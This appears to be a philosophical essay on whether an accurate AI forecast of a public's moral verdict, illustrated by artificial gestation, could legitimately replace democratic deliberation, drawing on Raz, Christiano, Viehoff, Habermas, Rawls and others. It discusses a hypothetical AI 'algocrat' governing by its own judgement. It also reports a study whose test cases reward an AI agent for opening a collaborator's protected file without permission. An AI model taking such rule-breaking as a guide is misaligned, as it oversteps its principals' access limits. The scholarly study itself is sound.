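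If an AI's rules guided people better than their own judgement, the same reasoning would give those rules authority. This reasoning fits an AI that gives good advice better than one that predicts a public verdict, since a director who knows more than the public might get worse guidance from the forecast than from her own judgement. Raz also sets two conditions that an AI might not meet. The first is that people must be able to know that the authority is legitimate, a requirement that Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. An opaque system could guide people very well without giving them a reliable way to tell. The second exempts matters on which it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. Most people would put choosing a spouse in that category, and the dispute is largely about whether a country's verdict on artificial gestation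 belongs there too.

Richard Arneson takes a simpler view in *Defending the purely instrumental account*. He argues that democracy, where it is legitimate, is legitimate because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. Judging consequences over time means comparing a standing practice of replacing deliberation with forecasts to a standing practice of deliberation, not one good forecast to one bad vote. If forecasts regularly replaced deliberation, a government could tamper with the system. Citizens who never decided anything might also stop informing themselves, and later forecasts would then be predicting worse opinions.

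These are good reasons for caution, but they are guesses about consequences and could be false. If they were, Arneson's account would favour the machine, and Lechterman thinks a consistent instrumentalist could even be obliged to hand it power.

Špecián (2024), in *Machine Advisors*, also judges democracy by how well it solves problems, but proposes a much milder change. Language models would replace human experts as advisers to assemblies, because they are available at any hour, explain things in plain language and can combine knowledge from many fields. The members would still debate and vote, partly to guard against advice that reflects the model's values instead of their own. Špecián considers this a more fundamental danger than invented facts. The arrangement is sensible for flawed machines, but the case for the vote would weaken as errors became rarer, because its purpose is to catch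 them.

### Rules people choose and rules they are given

In practice, the quality of a rule often depends on where it came from, though the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. *Estlund on Epistocracy* suggests that different procedures may make different options feasible, so the second-best option in a good set could be better than the best option in a poor one. For example, midwives who had spent years negotiating a licensing scheme for artificial wombs might help run it, but might refuse to work under an identical scheme based on an AI forecast.

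The economists Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) tested something close to this in *Institutions and Behavior*. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by cheating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both cheat. Groups then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner. A computer randomly either counted the votes or ignored them and picked the rule itself, and the players learned which had happened. The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. Because the computer intervened at random, the researchers could rule out that groups which vote for fines are more cooperative to begin with.

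This is the best evidence here that replacement could do worse even when judged by results, since the rule and its penalties were the same in both conditions. But the computer chose at random instead of forecasting the vote, and players may react better to a computer that imposes what they would have voted for. A version of the experiment in which the computer predicted the vote and imposed the predicted winner would test replacement directly.

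Psychologists have found that having a say also affects how fair a decision seems. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only after hearing that the target was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything rated it fairer than those who had not spoken.

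Political scientists are especially interested in losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues studied whether AI could strengthen it. They had 181 American crowd-workers vote on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some first did a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Some saw a chart that placed other participants by their predicted support for each proposal and let the viewer listen to clips from their interviews. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the interview, the chart, both or neither, making four groups of 42 to 48 people. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

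Among people who had not done the interview, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. Its estimated effect on their willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.06). The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but among those who had done it, the chart's effect on trust was 0.53 smaller, or about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted more negatively when they lost. One participant said of winning, "they must have listened", and admitted that they would not feel heard if they lost.

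If that explanation is right, participation may not always make people more willing to accept the result. A dozen years of public argument about artificial gestation would give many people a much greater stake in the result than a 45-minute interview would, and some of those on the losing side might be angrier than if nobody had asked them.

Some people say they would accept much more than a forecast. Lechterman cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31% in Britain, 40% in the United States and above 75% in China. The respondents were probably comparing AI with the politicians they had, and none had yet lost anything they cared about because of a decision made by AI. If acceptance made replacement legitimate, the same forecasting system might be legitimate in China but not in Britain.

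### Being accepted and deserving acceptance

Philosophers usually distinguish the authority a government has in fact from the authority it ought to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political authority, a state has de facto authority if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has the right to rule, though that belief could be false. Surveys and experiments on acceptance measure what people believe and do, so they alone cannot show that a decision deserved to be accepted.

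In the study by Fulay and colleagues, the chart increased people's trust in an outcome that no majority had produced. The votes decided nothing, because the researchers had fixed every result in advance so that each participant would lose. They also chose which profiles each person saw so that the average support on the chart matched the fixed result. This was a reasonable way to study losing. One participant correctly suspected that the percentages were not real. After hearing their own recording, the participant decided that the other people on the chart were genuine, which was also correct.

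Governments could use the same methods. They could adopt a forecast and then hold hearings, knowing from Lind, Kanfer and Earley's study of students that people may feel fairly treated even when they speak too late to change the decision. Someone who values public acceptance only because it keeps the peace would have no reason to object until the public found out.

A more demanding standard counts people's acceptance of a decision only if they would still accept it after learning how it was made. Suppose ministers imposed the predicted rules on artificial gestation and passed them off as the outcome of a national consultation. Clinics might comply for years. If a newspaper then revealed that the consultation had never taken place, many people would feel cheated, including some who liked the rules, even though the rules would be no worse than before.

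## Legitimacy that rests on equality, authorship and taking part

Results-based accounts have trouble explaining why people would feel cheated by a fake consultation that produced good rules, unless the deception itself did some harm. Intrinsic accounts explain this more easily because, on these accounts, a procedure confers legitimacy through its own features, apart from its results. Their defenders disagree about whether a real consultation would have supplied equality, a share in making the law, or the value of taking part.

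Lovett and Zuehl (2022), in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, motivate intrinsic accounts by observing that an autocracy could easily have better consequences than a democracy. They think a country whose benevolent dictator prevented famine, kept the peace and respected everyone's rights would still lack something. But a dictator is a poor model for a forecast, because a dictator's wishes prevail whatever anyone else would have chosen. Intrinsic accounts face a harder test if the AI's prediction about artificial gestation is accurate and both the forecast and the deliberation it predicts give every citizen equal weight.

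### Equality that people can see

Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* that a society making laws must treat people as equals in ways they can see are equal. He calls this the principle of public equality. Visibility matters because people disagree about what equal treatment is. A minister might sincerely try to give equal weight to women who face dangerous pregnancies and to people who think artificial wombs degrade motherhood, and one side might still think it was being ignored.

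Christiano (2011), *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that an equal say in making laws, together with liberal rights and a minimum of economic resources, solves this problem. People can see that they have equal votes even when they cannot agree on whether the resulting law is just. A law's good content does not fully make up for the loss of that equal say. When a court rightly strikes down an unjust statute, Christiano thinks it would have been better still if the legislature had decided rightly itself.

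An opaque forecast fails Christiano's test even if it weighs everyone equally, because citizens would have to trust that it does. A transparent forecast does better, because if the method were simple enough to check, each citizen could confirm that her expected opinion had counted as much as anyone else's.

But her expected opinion may differ from her actual one. A nurse who opposes artificial gestation today would count as a supporter if the system correctly predicted that ten years of argument would change her mind. Christiano believes people have a fundamental interest in having their judgements about justice respected, and the nurse could reasonably feel that nobody had respected hers, even if the system had treated everyone else the same way.

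Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, sees no reason why respecting people's judgement should require obeying the laws they voted for, as Christiano claims. He accepts that it requires protecting free speech and perhaps giving each person a vote. But a citizen who obeys a law she considers mistaken cannot be honouring the majority's judgement as correct. If he is right, public equality may entitle the nurse to a vote on artificial gestation, but it does not explain why the outcome of the vote would bind her when a forecast would not.

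### Having no superiors

The political philosopher Niko Kolodny objects to unequal political power because it places some people above others. Lovett and Zuehl describe him as holding that such inequality is part of an objectionable social hierarchy, similar to hereditary caste, and that democracy is valuable because it avoids adding to that hierarchy.

Viehoff defends a similar ideal, which he models on friendship and marriage. He describes a couple who care equally about each other's interests and have the same rights, but one spouse has much greater resources and can use them to make threats or offers. That spouse will end up making most of the decisions about their life together. Viehoff thinks they are not equals, even if the stronger spouse always uses this power for their common good. His remedy is "nonsubjection", which means that both partners have roughly equal power over the relationship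 and are committed to keeping it that way.

He derives a duty to obey from this ideal. Citizens disagree about which rules are best, but on many matters they need common ones. The strongest party could impose them. If only one company made artificial wombs, for instance, it could refuse to supply any clinic that rejected its preferred terms. That would settle the matter, but by subjecting everyone else to the company. If citizens rule out such methods and still disagree, they cannot use their opinions about justice to settle on a common rule. They need a decision over which nobody had more control than anyone else, and they have to treat it as binding. Otherwise, whoever had the power to depart from it would again control the outcome.

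This argument requires surprisingly little of the procedure. Viehoff bases authority on no citizen having more of a say than another, so citizens need not have any say at all. Flipping a coin would meet this requirement, and so would submitting the dispute to an impartial arbitrator. The arbitrator has far more power than the people in the dispute, but is not a party to their relationship and so cannot make it unequal. Viehoff accepts that self-rule is also valuable and may explain why people prefer voting to arbitration, but he doesn't think it creates the duty to obey.

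An accurate and even-handed forecast closely resembles an arbitrator's ruling, so on Viehoff's account it could have authority. That makes it harder to use equality to explain why people must decide for themselves.

### Lechterman's challenge

Lechterman takes the argument further with a more extreme machine, which he calls an algocrat. It would read everything in digital form, from Confucius to restaurant menus, and nobody would doubt that it was cleverer than they were. It would govern by its own judgement about justice and the common good. It would know what citizens wanted but decide for itself which of their preferences deserved attention.

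Egalitarians usually object to unequal power because it implies that some people are wiser or worthier than others. Lechterman replies that the algocrat is not a person and has no continuing social relations with anyone. Unlike a dictator or plutocrat, it would not live among the people it rules or expect privileges from them. Lechterman thinks the egalitarian case for democracy would become difficult to sustain if the algocrat also produced dramatically better laws.

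A forecasting system is even harder for egalitarians to exclude because, unlike the algocrat, it doesn't set aside anyone's preferences as unreasonable. Lovett and Zuehl reach a similar result with an imaginary algorithm, created by a reliable deity, that turns facts about social conditions into perfectly just laws. Everyone under the algorithm is equally powerless, so nobody has a political superior. Yet Lovett and Zuehl are confident that a country would lose something by replacing its legislature with the algorithm, and they infer that democracy's value cannot lie in equality alone. Kolodny would probably resist this inference, since he thinks that anything wrong with being bound by an old constitution, written by people now dead, lies only in its effects.

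The most practical reply to Lechterman is that real systems have owners, engineers and officials, who do live among us. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that when a language model produces a collective decision, nobody can guarantee that the decision was free of outside influence. High stakes would also give people an incentive to manipulate it. An engineer who could quietly adjust the predicted rules on artificial gestation would have more power over those rules than a million voters. If Viehoff is right about marriage, her power would be objectionable even if she never used it.

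Even perfectly honest operators would have to decide which questions go to the system, how long a deliberation it should predict, and when new evidence calls for a new forecast. Any of these choices could change the result. A country could put them to a vote, publish the code and let rival parties inspect the system, much as they watch ballots being counted. The better these safeguards worked, the weaker this reply to Lechterman would be. It is a strong reason not to let a company or a ministry impose its own forecasts, but it doesn't count against a forecast that nobody could skew.

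Another reply is that people who are equally powerless are not really equals. Revel and Pénigaud borrow from the philosopher Philip Pettit the idea that a democratic state needs collective control "in which individuals equally share". It is odd to say that people share control if none of them has any. Viehoff's counterexample is that parents and teachers greatly restrict children's friendships, yet it still matters whether two friends have equal control over what is left to them. So people can be equals under rules that none of them made. Few adults would be happy to be equals in the way that schoolchildren are, but they would be missing self-government rather than equality.

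### Being an author of the law

Lovett and Zuehl think self-government is valuable in the same way as choosing one's own career or spouse. Someone who chose her husband has something she would lack if a lottery had assigned him to her, even if he were just as good a match. They call this authorship. A person is an author of some part of her life only if her own intentions helped to bring it about, so approving of it is not enough.

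No citizen controls the law alone, so Lovett and Zuehl argue that citizens can only be its joint authors. A group has a joint intention to do something if three conditions hold:

1. Each member aims at the group's doing it.
2. Each member has a plan to contribute, and the plans are compatible.
3. Most members are ready to carry out their plans if, and only if, they think enough of the others will do the same.

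Two people who agree to paint their house blue, and then paint it, are joint authors of its colour. Lovett and Zuehl extend the idea to American voters in 1932. If many Democrats elected Franklin Roosevelt because they wanted to create social security together, and this shared aim led to the law, they were its joint authors.

A predicted verdict fails this test however accurate it is. If people campaigned for licensed artificial gestation and won, the resulting law would express their joint intention. But if the government instead passed the law because it predicted their victory, the content would be the same, but they would never have formed that intention. Lovett and Zuehl make this point about legislatures chosen by lottery. Supporters of these legislatures may say that better-informed citizens would have agreed with the result, but Lovett and Zuehl call such hypothetical connections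 "immaterial".

A defender of replacement could answer that the connection is not purely hypothetical, because the system uses data about real citizens and would have made a different forecast if the citizens had been different. But someone whose shopping habits help to predict the rules on artificial gestation is not trying to shape those rules. She influences the outcome roughly as a patient influences a diagnosis. If people changed their habits to shift the forecast, they might become authors, because they would be using their data as a crude kind of vote.

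Citizens could also be authors of the forecasting system itself. Lovett and Zuehl discuss small societies in which elders rule only as long as the community supports them. The community is an author of the elders' rule but not of their particular decisions. The same would be true of citizens who voted to be bound by forecasts and could easily reverse that decision.

#### The outvoted minority

Suppose a vote on licensing artificial wombs would have gone 55% to 45%. Lovett and Zuehl accept that the losers would not have been authors of a rule they opposed. Strangely, then, replacing the vote with an accurate AI prediction would deprive only the 55% of authorship, even though they get the rule they would have voted for.

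If a forecast replaced the vote, the minority would lose a less direct kind of authorship. Lovett and Zuehl point out that today's losers have often won in the past, and that people who disagree on a policy's details can share authorship of its general character. People who disagree about whether Britain's National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion can still share an intention that it should exist. Opponents of artificial wombs might likewise have joined supporters in insisting that no clinic operate without a licence. Both sides could also have shared authorship of the country's choice to settle the matter by voting. A group that is always outvoted would lose much less, since Lovett and Zuehl admit that permanent minorities have little authorship to begin with.

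#### One voter among millions

The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant thought that an individual's influence in a large modern state was "lost in the multitude". If so, a forecast of society's verdict would take little away from anyone. Lovett and Zuehl reply that Constant's worry rests on the assumption that a person's authorship shrinks with her individual influence. They think authorship depends instead on the influence of the joint intention, which can be enormous because millions of people share it. Each person needs to make only some causal contribution, as each atom in a brick does when the brick breaks a window.

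Viehoff disagrees about what autonomy requires. He argues that when democratic decisions bind people, each citizen gains a tiny share of control over many other lives but loses a large share of control over her own, which is a bad trade for anyone who values running her own life. This objection applies to real votes at least as much as to forecasts, and it does not help settle the parts of a new option that need a single rule.

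Lovett and Zuehl's answer to Constant is convincing for people who really did act together, but there may not be many of them. The MPs who approved mitochondrial donation in 2015 had won their seats almost five years earlier, and few voters can have chosen a candidate on that issue. Lovett and Zuehl say representatives can still connect citizens to policy if voters pick candidates who share their views or punish those who diverge. But they accept that politically apathetic people miss out on authorship and that ignorant or irrational voters get less of it. In a real deliberation about artificial wombs, the authors would include campaigners, patients and the voters who cared about the issue, but much of the country might be left out.

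#### Alienation

Lechterman reports a related argument that people would reasonably feel alienated from laws that did not come from their own agency. Even if an AI ruled in their interests, they could not fully see the social world as something they had made. He is unsure how much this matters, and suspects that many people would put up with the alienation in exchange for a dramatic reduction in injustice.

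People already live under many rules they had no part in making, because they inherit most of their laws. Someone born after the verdict on artificial gestation would not have helped make the rules, whether society had reached that verdict itself or an AI had predicted it. She could join a campaign to change rules that society had made, but if predictions replaced society's decisions, she would have to wait for the system to predict a different verdict. She could still help make many other laws if forecasts settled only one new option, but if they settled every new option, no generation would have made the rules for any of them.

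### What people gain by taking part

Cosmos Institute distinguishes between collecting citizens' preferences and forming citizens, and offers ancient Athens as a model of forming them. The Assembly met about forty times a year, and most male citizens spent a year on a council chosen by lot. A handful of administrators could have decided things much faster. John Stuart Mill hoped that even occasional public duties would have some of the same effect, by making a private citizen "weigh interests not his own".

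Athens gave political rights to about 30,000 men out of at least 250,000 residents, and the essay concedes that modern institutions form citizens rather badly. Its argument also depends partly on what taking part does for people. If juries and local councils gave people enough practice in self-government, a country could use a forecast of its moral verdict on artificial gestation without losing that benefit. On an intrinsic account, political activity has to be good for people even when it doesn't improve them.

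Lazar and Manuali assess uses of AI in politics against six democratic values. They count equality, authorisation and participation as valuable in themselves, and the other three as valuable mainly for what they help people achieve. One use they consider is an AI stand-in that predicts a voter's preferences and represents her in a collective decision. Current models are too unreliable for this, but Lazar and Manuali ask what would follow if the stand-ins worked well.

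| Value | Meaning | AI stand-ins that work well |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Everyone has an equal right to contribute to decisions about political power | No specific failure identified |
| Authorisation | Citizens control the people who act for them and hold them to account | No specific failure identified |
| Participation | Citizens exercise civic virtue, which is part of a good life | Fail, because citizens delegate the activity |
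| Conciliation | Rivals find compromises, and losers have clear reasons to accept defeat | Probably fail, because losers cannot see how the decision came about |
| Transformation | People change their political preferences by engaging with one another | Fail, because citizens do not meet their opponents |
| Collective intelligence | Many people pool what they know and decide better | Doubtful, because stand-ins may be less varied and live argument brings out new ideas |

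Lazar and Manuali think that good stand-ins could represent people more faithfully than politicians do, with little effort from citizens, and that the experiment is worth running. But they ultimately judge the idea a bad one on first principles.

A forecast of a whole deliberation avoids some of these failures. A stand-in trained on an initial survey treats its user's opinions as fixed, but an accurate forecast would account for how argument changes them. Collective intelligence is also no longer a problem, for the same reason that Landemore's argument from diversity did not count against an accurate forecast. Conciliation would depend on whether losers could understand and trust the method, and the forecast would do no more for participation than the stand-in does.

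Lazar and Manuali think that transformation, or changing one's mind through a real exchange with an opponent, is valuable in its own right. A woman whose sister died in childbirth might want artificial wombs to be available to everyone, while her neighbour, a union official, worries that employers will push their staff to use them. After years of meetings, she comes to support a ban on employers paying for artificial wombs, and he comes to accept licensed clinics. An accurate forecast would give them the same rules, but she would never have conceded anything to him, and he would have no reason to think she had listened.

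Years of argument about something so personal might also leave the two of them not speaking. Lazar and Manuali stress that real politics takes place amid unequal power and partisan conflict. They suspect that experiments with AI-assisted discussion go well partly because participants have little at stake. Replacing debate with a prediction therefore removes a chance of better relations between opponents, and sometimes that chance is poor. A system that could predict the verdict accurately might also predict how bitter the debate would be.

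### Objections that a transparent system would meet

Revel and Pénigaud give three reasons against making AI-generated collective judgements binding. They also doubt that there is a single collective will for such a system to find, but these reasons would matter even if there were one. Transparency would address some of these reasons better than others.

One objection to relying on AI predictions of society's moral verdicts is that people cannot inspect the process that produces them. Revel and Pénigaud hold that legitimacy depends on informed consent, and that nobody can commit to something they do not understand. Voters determine how an election records their preferences, because each casts one vote. A language model turns people's words into a result through steps that nobody can readily follow. A sufficiently transparent system would remove this objection, but publishing its code would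 not be enough. The openness that Revel and Pénigaud value in voting must extend to people who have never read code, and a neural network that only specialists understand would not offer them that.

Their next reason is that people could not contest the decision as equals. One worry is that citizens cannot verify whether the system treated everyone's input equally, which transparency would solve. The other is accountability, because elected officials can have principles they care about, and citizens can blame them for betraying those principles. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything and bears no responsibility for what it produces.

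A minister who adopted a forecast could take responsibility for it, but even with complete transparency, people would be less able to contest the rule. Suppose someone thinks it unjust to forbid employers to pay for artificial gestation. She could overturn the predicted rule only by showing that the public would have decided differently. The minister might agree that the ban is unjust and still have to enforce it. In a legislature, members can vote against a proposal because they think it unjust.

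The remaining reason is that people would defer blindly, a danger Lafont also emphasises. Revel and Pénigaud compare reliance on a supposedly superintelligent system to rule by those who know best. They fear that citizens would lose the self-respect that comes from seeing themselves as people whose claims count. Relying on a forecast of the public's verdict would require less deference than relying on a moral oracle, since the forecast predicts only what the public would decide, not what is right.

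Transparency might make deference less blind but no less complete, because the better people understood why the forecasts were reliable, the less reason they would have to dispute them. Revel and Pénigaud also warn that anyone who claimed to embody perfectly what the people want could silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. The nurse who opposes artificial gestation would be in an uncomfortable position if officials could correctly tell her that she was going to change her mind. This reason still holds, but its strength depends on whether people would really stop arguing, which is an empirical question.

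### How much each account counts against replacement

Kolodny's and Viehoff's accounts give a strong reason to reject a forecast that a company or ministry controls, but no reason to reject one that nobody can manipulate. Controlled forecasts may be the more important case for the foreseeable future. Christiano's account counts against any forecast that citizens cannot check. If they can check it, his account supports only the narrower complaint of people like the nurse, whose predicted opinion replaced her actual one.

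Authorship best supports the premise that people must decide for themselves, because better prediction does not make anyone an author. The value of taking part supports it in the same way. But both reasons have limited weight. Many citizens would contribute little to the real verdict, and a woman facing a dangerous pregnancy could reasonably care more about getting access to the machine than about who wrote the rules for it.

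Their weight also depends on how often a country relies on forecasts. A country that used a forecast for one urgent option and decided everything else itself would give up a little self-government. If it used forecasts for every new option, its citizens would gradually come to live under a body of law that none of them had argued for.

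## Whether moral verdicts are made or found by deliberation

The arguments from authorship and participation explain what citizens lose when a forecast settles a question for them, but they don't cast doubt on the forecast itself. A more radical argument does, by holding that before a society has deliberated about artificial gestation, there is no right verdict for an AI to predict, only a fact about what people will say.

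The claim that deliberation makes moral verdicts could mean only that a verdict doesn't exist until people have deliberated. That is true, but it doesn't rule out predicting the verdict, since forecasters predict tomorrow's rain quite well before it exists. The argument needs the stronger claim that deliberation makes a verdict right. If so, an AI could foresee every speech in a dozen years of debate and still have nothing to report about right and wrong, because the debate that would settle the matter had not taken place.

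Constructivists hold that a suitable procedure makes at least some moral verdicts true, whereas realists hold that a good procedure leads people to truths that were there already. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* introduces the dispute through Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or things are pious because the gods love them. If a good inquiry would lead people to license artificial wombs, a constructivist would say that this makes licensing them right, while a realist would say that the inquiry would lead there because licensing them is already right.

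### The cake, the trial and the gamble

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished three relations between a procedure and a just result. His first example is people sharing a cake, where equal slices are assumed to be fair. If whoever cuts the cake gets the last slice, she will cut it equally to avoid getting a small one. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because the standard of fairness is independent of the procedure and the procedure is sure to meet it. His example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, but even a properly run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person.

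Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people freely make fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair. Rawls insists that people must actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution could have come from a series of fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair.

No procedure is sure to get moral questions right, so a verdict on artificial gestation differs from the division of the cake. The people debating it would mostly behave as if they were at a trial. A doctor who tells an inquiry that unlicensed clinics are wrong means that they are already wrong, whatever the inquiry decides, and if it disagrees, she will think the inquiry is mistaken. On this model, which epistemic accounts of legitimacy share, a forecast of the verdict is second-hand evidence about the moral truth.

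Parts of the verdict look more like the gamble. Someone has to set the week of development after which nobody may switch the machine off. Suppose there are good reasons against any limit before week 18 or after week 24, but no reason to prefer a particular week in between. Then week 21 isn't the right limit before Parliament decides, but if Parliament settles on it after a fair debate, that choice makes it right.

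Even so, Rawls's reason for requiring a real procedure does not quite rule out a forecast. He objects to relying on what could have happened, because that would justify almost anything. An accurate forecast identifies what would have happened, which is far more specific. Suppose a machine correctly predicts that Ben would lose £100 to Anna on the next roll of the dice. If Ben has not agreed to bet, taking his money is theft. If they have both agreed to bet and are happy to use the machine instead of the dice, it is hard to see what is unfair about Ben paying. So Ben's acceptance of a way to settle the bet seems to matter more than the roll. A government that adopted a forecast nobody had agreed to be bound by would be like someone taking Ben's money before he had agreed to bet.

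### Four accounts of what makes a verdict right

Rawls gave the best-known statement of constructivism in lectures in 1980. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that apart from the procedure of constructing principles of justice, "there are no moral facts". His procedure is the original position, an imagined meeting whose members choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". The veil hides their own class, talents, religion and generation from them, so they cannot favour people like themselves. In these lectures, Rawls thought that justice consists in the principles the members would choose, and he denied that they have an unusually clear view of justice.

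According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024), Rawls later restricted the view to political principles and said that "not everything" is constructed. The original position starts from an ideal of citizens as free and equal, which the procedure does not produce.

T. M. Scanlon's test, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, covers right and wrong more generally. An act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably refuse to accept as the basis for an "informed, unforced, general agreement". Suppose one genetic parent wants to switch off the artificial womb without consulting the other. Under the test, what matters is whether anyone would have reasonable grounds for rejecting principles that allow this, not who in fact complained. A father too shy to speak at a public meeting may have a much better objection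 than the man shouting from the back. Scanlon also holds that the reasons people would bring to such an agreement exist independently of the procedure.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wants people to hold the discussion. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) sets out a discourse principle: norms are valid only if they "could meet with the acceptance of all concerned in practical discourse". A further principle, for moral norms, requires that everyone be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests and values if everybody follows the norm.

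Habermas objects to Immanuel Kant's idea that a person can test a rule alone by imagining herself in everyone else's place. He thinks Kant overlooked how much people's traditions shape how they understand themselves. An atheist who tries to imagine being a devout mother of five may only imagine being an atheist with five children. *Habermas’ Theory of Discourse Ethics* explains that Habermas has the same objection to Rawls, whose original position allows one person to justify a norm without talking to anyone it affects. Rawls would accept this description, since he says that anyone can "simulate the deliberations" of the original position at any time, and that one person picked at random can represent everyone behind the veil of ignorance because they all reason alike.

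The American philosopher Sharon Street argues that what a person has reason to do depends on the values they start with, once those values are made coherent, so there is no single answer for everyone. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty, would have no reason to stop torturing people if he valued torture above everything else. The nurse who opposes artificial gestation and a colleague who welcomes it might therefore both be right given their own values, in which case no national verdict would be true for both.

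David Copp's view suits a national verdict better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes it as the view that true moral standards are those it would be rational for a society to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. But a country might not make the rational choice.

### An ideal procedure or an actual one

Anyone who uses constructivism against forecasts has to say which procedure makes a verdict right, and there is a difficulty whether that procedure is ideal or actual. If an ideal, imagined procedure is enough, nobody needs to deliberate, because an AI that correctly worked out what ideal deliberators would conclude would have the right verdict.

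If only an actual procedure can make a moral verdict, the verdict seems to depend on accidents that affect the procedure. Suppose a fire at a clinic destroys three artificial wombs a week before a vote on licensing them, and a narrow majority in favor becomes a narrow majority against. It is hard to believe that the fire made artificial gestation wrong. Prejudice creates the same problem on a larger scale.

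#### Taking the ideal procedure

Rawls and Scanlon appeal to an ideal procedure, as do Copp and Street in different ways, so they can accept that a prediction might give the right answer. An AI that simulated the original position well would be doing what Rawls did when he worked out his principles, which did not usurp the functions of Congress. To conclude that the AI may therefore impose those principles would be to infer authority from expertise, which Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy.

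Choosing the ideal procedure also helps the public's forecaster less than it appears to, because the AI would need to predict what ideal deliberators would say, not what the country's actual voters would say. The two predictions differ when real deliberation goes badly, which is when a correct moral answer would be most useful.

Street's version has a problem when a person's values change. If ten years of argument would change the nurse's mind, her present and later values support different conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports criticism that Street's view cannot properly explain how people's moral outlooks improve over time. A forecast that counted the nurse as a future supporter would show what is true given values she does not yet hold.

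#### Taking the actual procedure

Habermas comes closest to favoring actual deliberation, but his discourse principle complicates this because it concerns what people could accept. A norm that everyone accepts today may fail this test if they would have rejected it in a fuller discussion. Perhaps real discussion matters only because people are bad at imagining how others see the world, a limit that a good enough AI might not share.

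Habermas has another reason, which would remain even if predictions improved. He holds that agreement on a moral norm helps to make the norm valid, whereas agreement that an artificial womb is safe does nothing to make it safe. Agreement on a norm expresses both the fallible reasoning of people trying to convince one another and the freedom of people who see themselves as authors of their own rules. In moral insight, he writes, construction and discovery are "interwoven". An accurate forecast could supply only the discovery. This is constructivism's best support for the argument from procedural legitimacy, and it relies on much the same idea of authorship as Lovett and Zuehl do.

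Since Habermas regards the reasoning as fallible, he can also say that citizens should reopen the question if the fire distorted their vote. That is sensible, but it treats the vote as evidence of what a better discussion would support, and so relies on the ideal procedure again. His demand for real discussion is also hard to meet here because the people concerned include the children whom the machines would gestate, and they cannot take part. Somebody has to imagine what they would say, and Habermas thinks people do this badly.

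Revel and Pénigaud reach a related conclusion about politics without a theory of moral truth. They argue that the collective will is indeterminate and that no version of it exists independently of a procedure. A poll or an election produces what they call a "reasonable representation" of it, which responds to real changes in what people think but is never the will itself. The public dialogue on mitochondrial donation fits this description, since its strands gave different pictures of British opinion. If Revel and Pénigaud are right, neither a forecaster nor the winner of an election can claim to have found what the people want independently of any procedure. The winner's claim to office has to rest on the rules people use for choosing governments.

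### Resource-rational contractualism

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems around the ideal procedure. They start from contractualism, which bases moral decisions on agreements that the people affected would make under suitable conditions. Working out such an agreement in full usually takes too much time and effort, so they want AI systems to approximate it and to put in more effort only when it is worthwhile. A system might follow an existing rule, simulate a negotiation or ask people to hold a real one.

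One version of their proposal chooses the method m that maximises

E[Π Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)].

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is how much person i gains from it compared with having no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. Π means the gains are multiplied, and E means the expected value. Multiplying favours arrangements that benefit everyone. If parents and nurses on a ward of artificial wombs each gain 4 from one set of visiting hours, the product is 16. If another set gives the parents 7 and the nurses 2, the total gain rises from 8 to 9, but the product falls to 14.

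Suppose we score each method by multiplying the parties' gains, then subtracting 6 for simulating a negotiation or 1 for applying a standard hospital rule. Simulation would find the better arrangement, with a product of 16, while the rule would lead to gains of 4 and 3, a product of 12. The rule therefore scores higher, 11 to 10. If everybody's gains doubled, the products would rise to 64 and 48, and simulation would score higher, 58 to 47.

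Levine and colleagues tested part of the idea on four language models, using 240 invented cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody could contact. In the easy half of the cases, the ordinary rule gave the right answer. In the hard half, everyone stood to benefit from breaking the rule, so the researchers reasoned that the person it protected would have agreed. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models told to choose a method first usually saved the negotiation for the hard cases, and their accuracy and answer length fell in between.

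The experiment counted a model's answer as correct when it matched the one the researchers had written, based on what they thought the parties would agree to. It therefore shows that models can follow this style of reasoning and reach the conclusions the researchers expect, but not that real people would accept the agreements. Deciding whether to open a colleague's file is also very different from deciding how human beings may be created.

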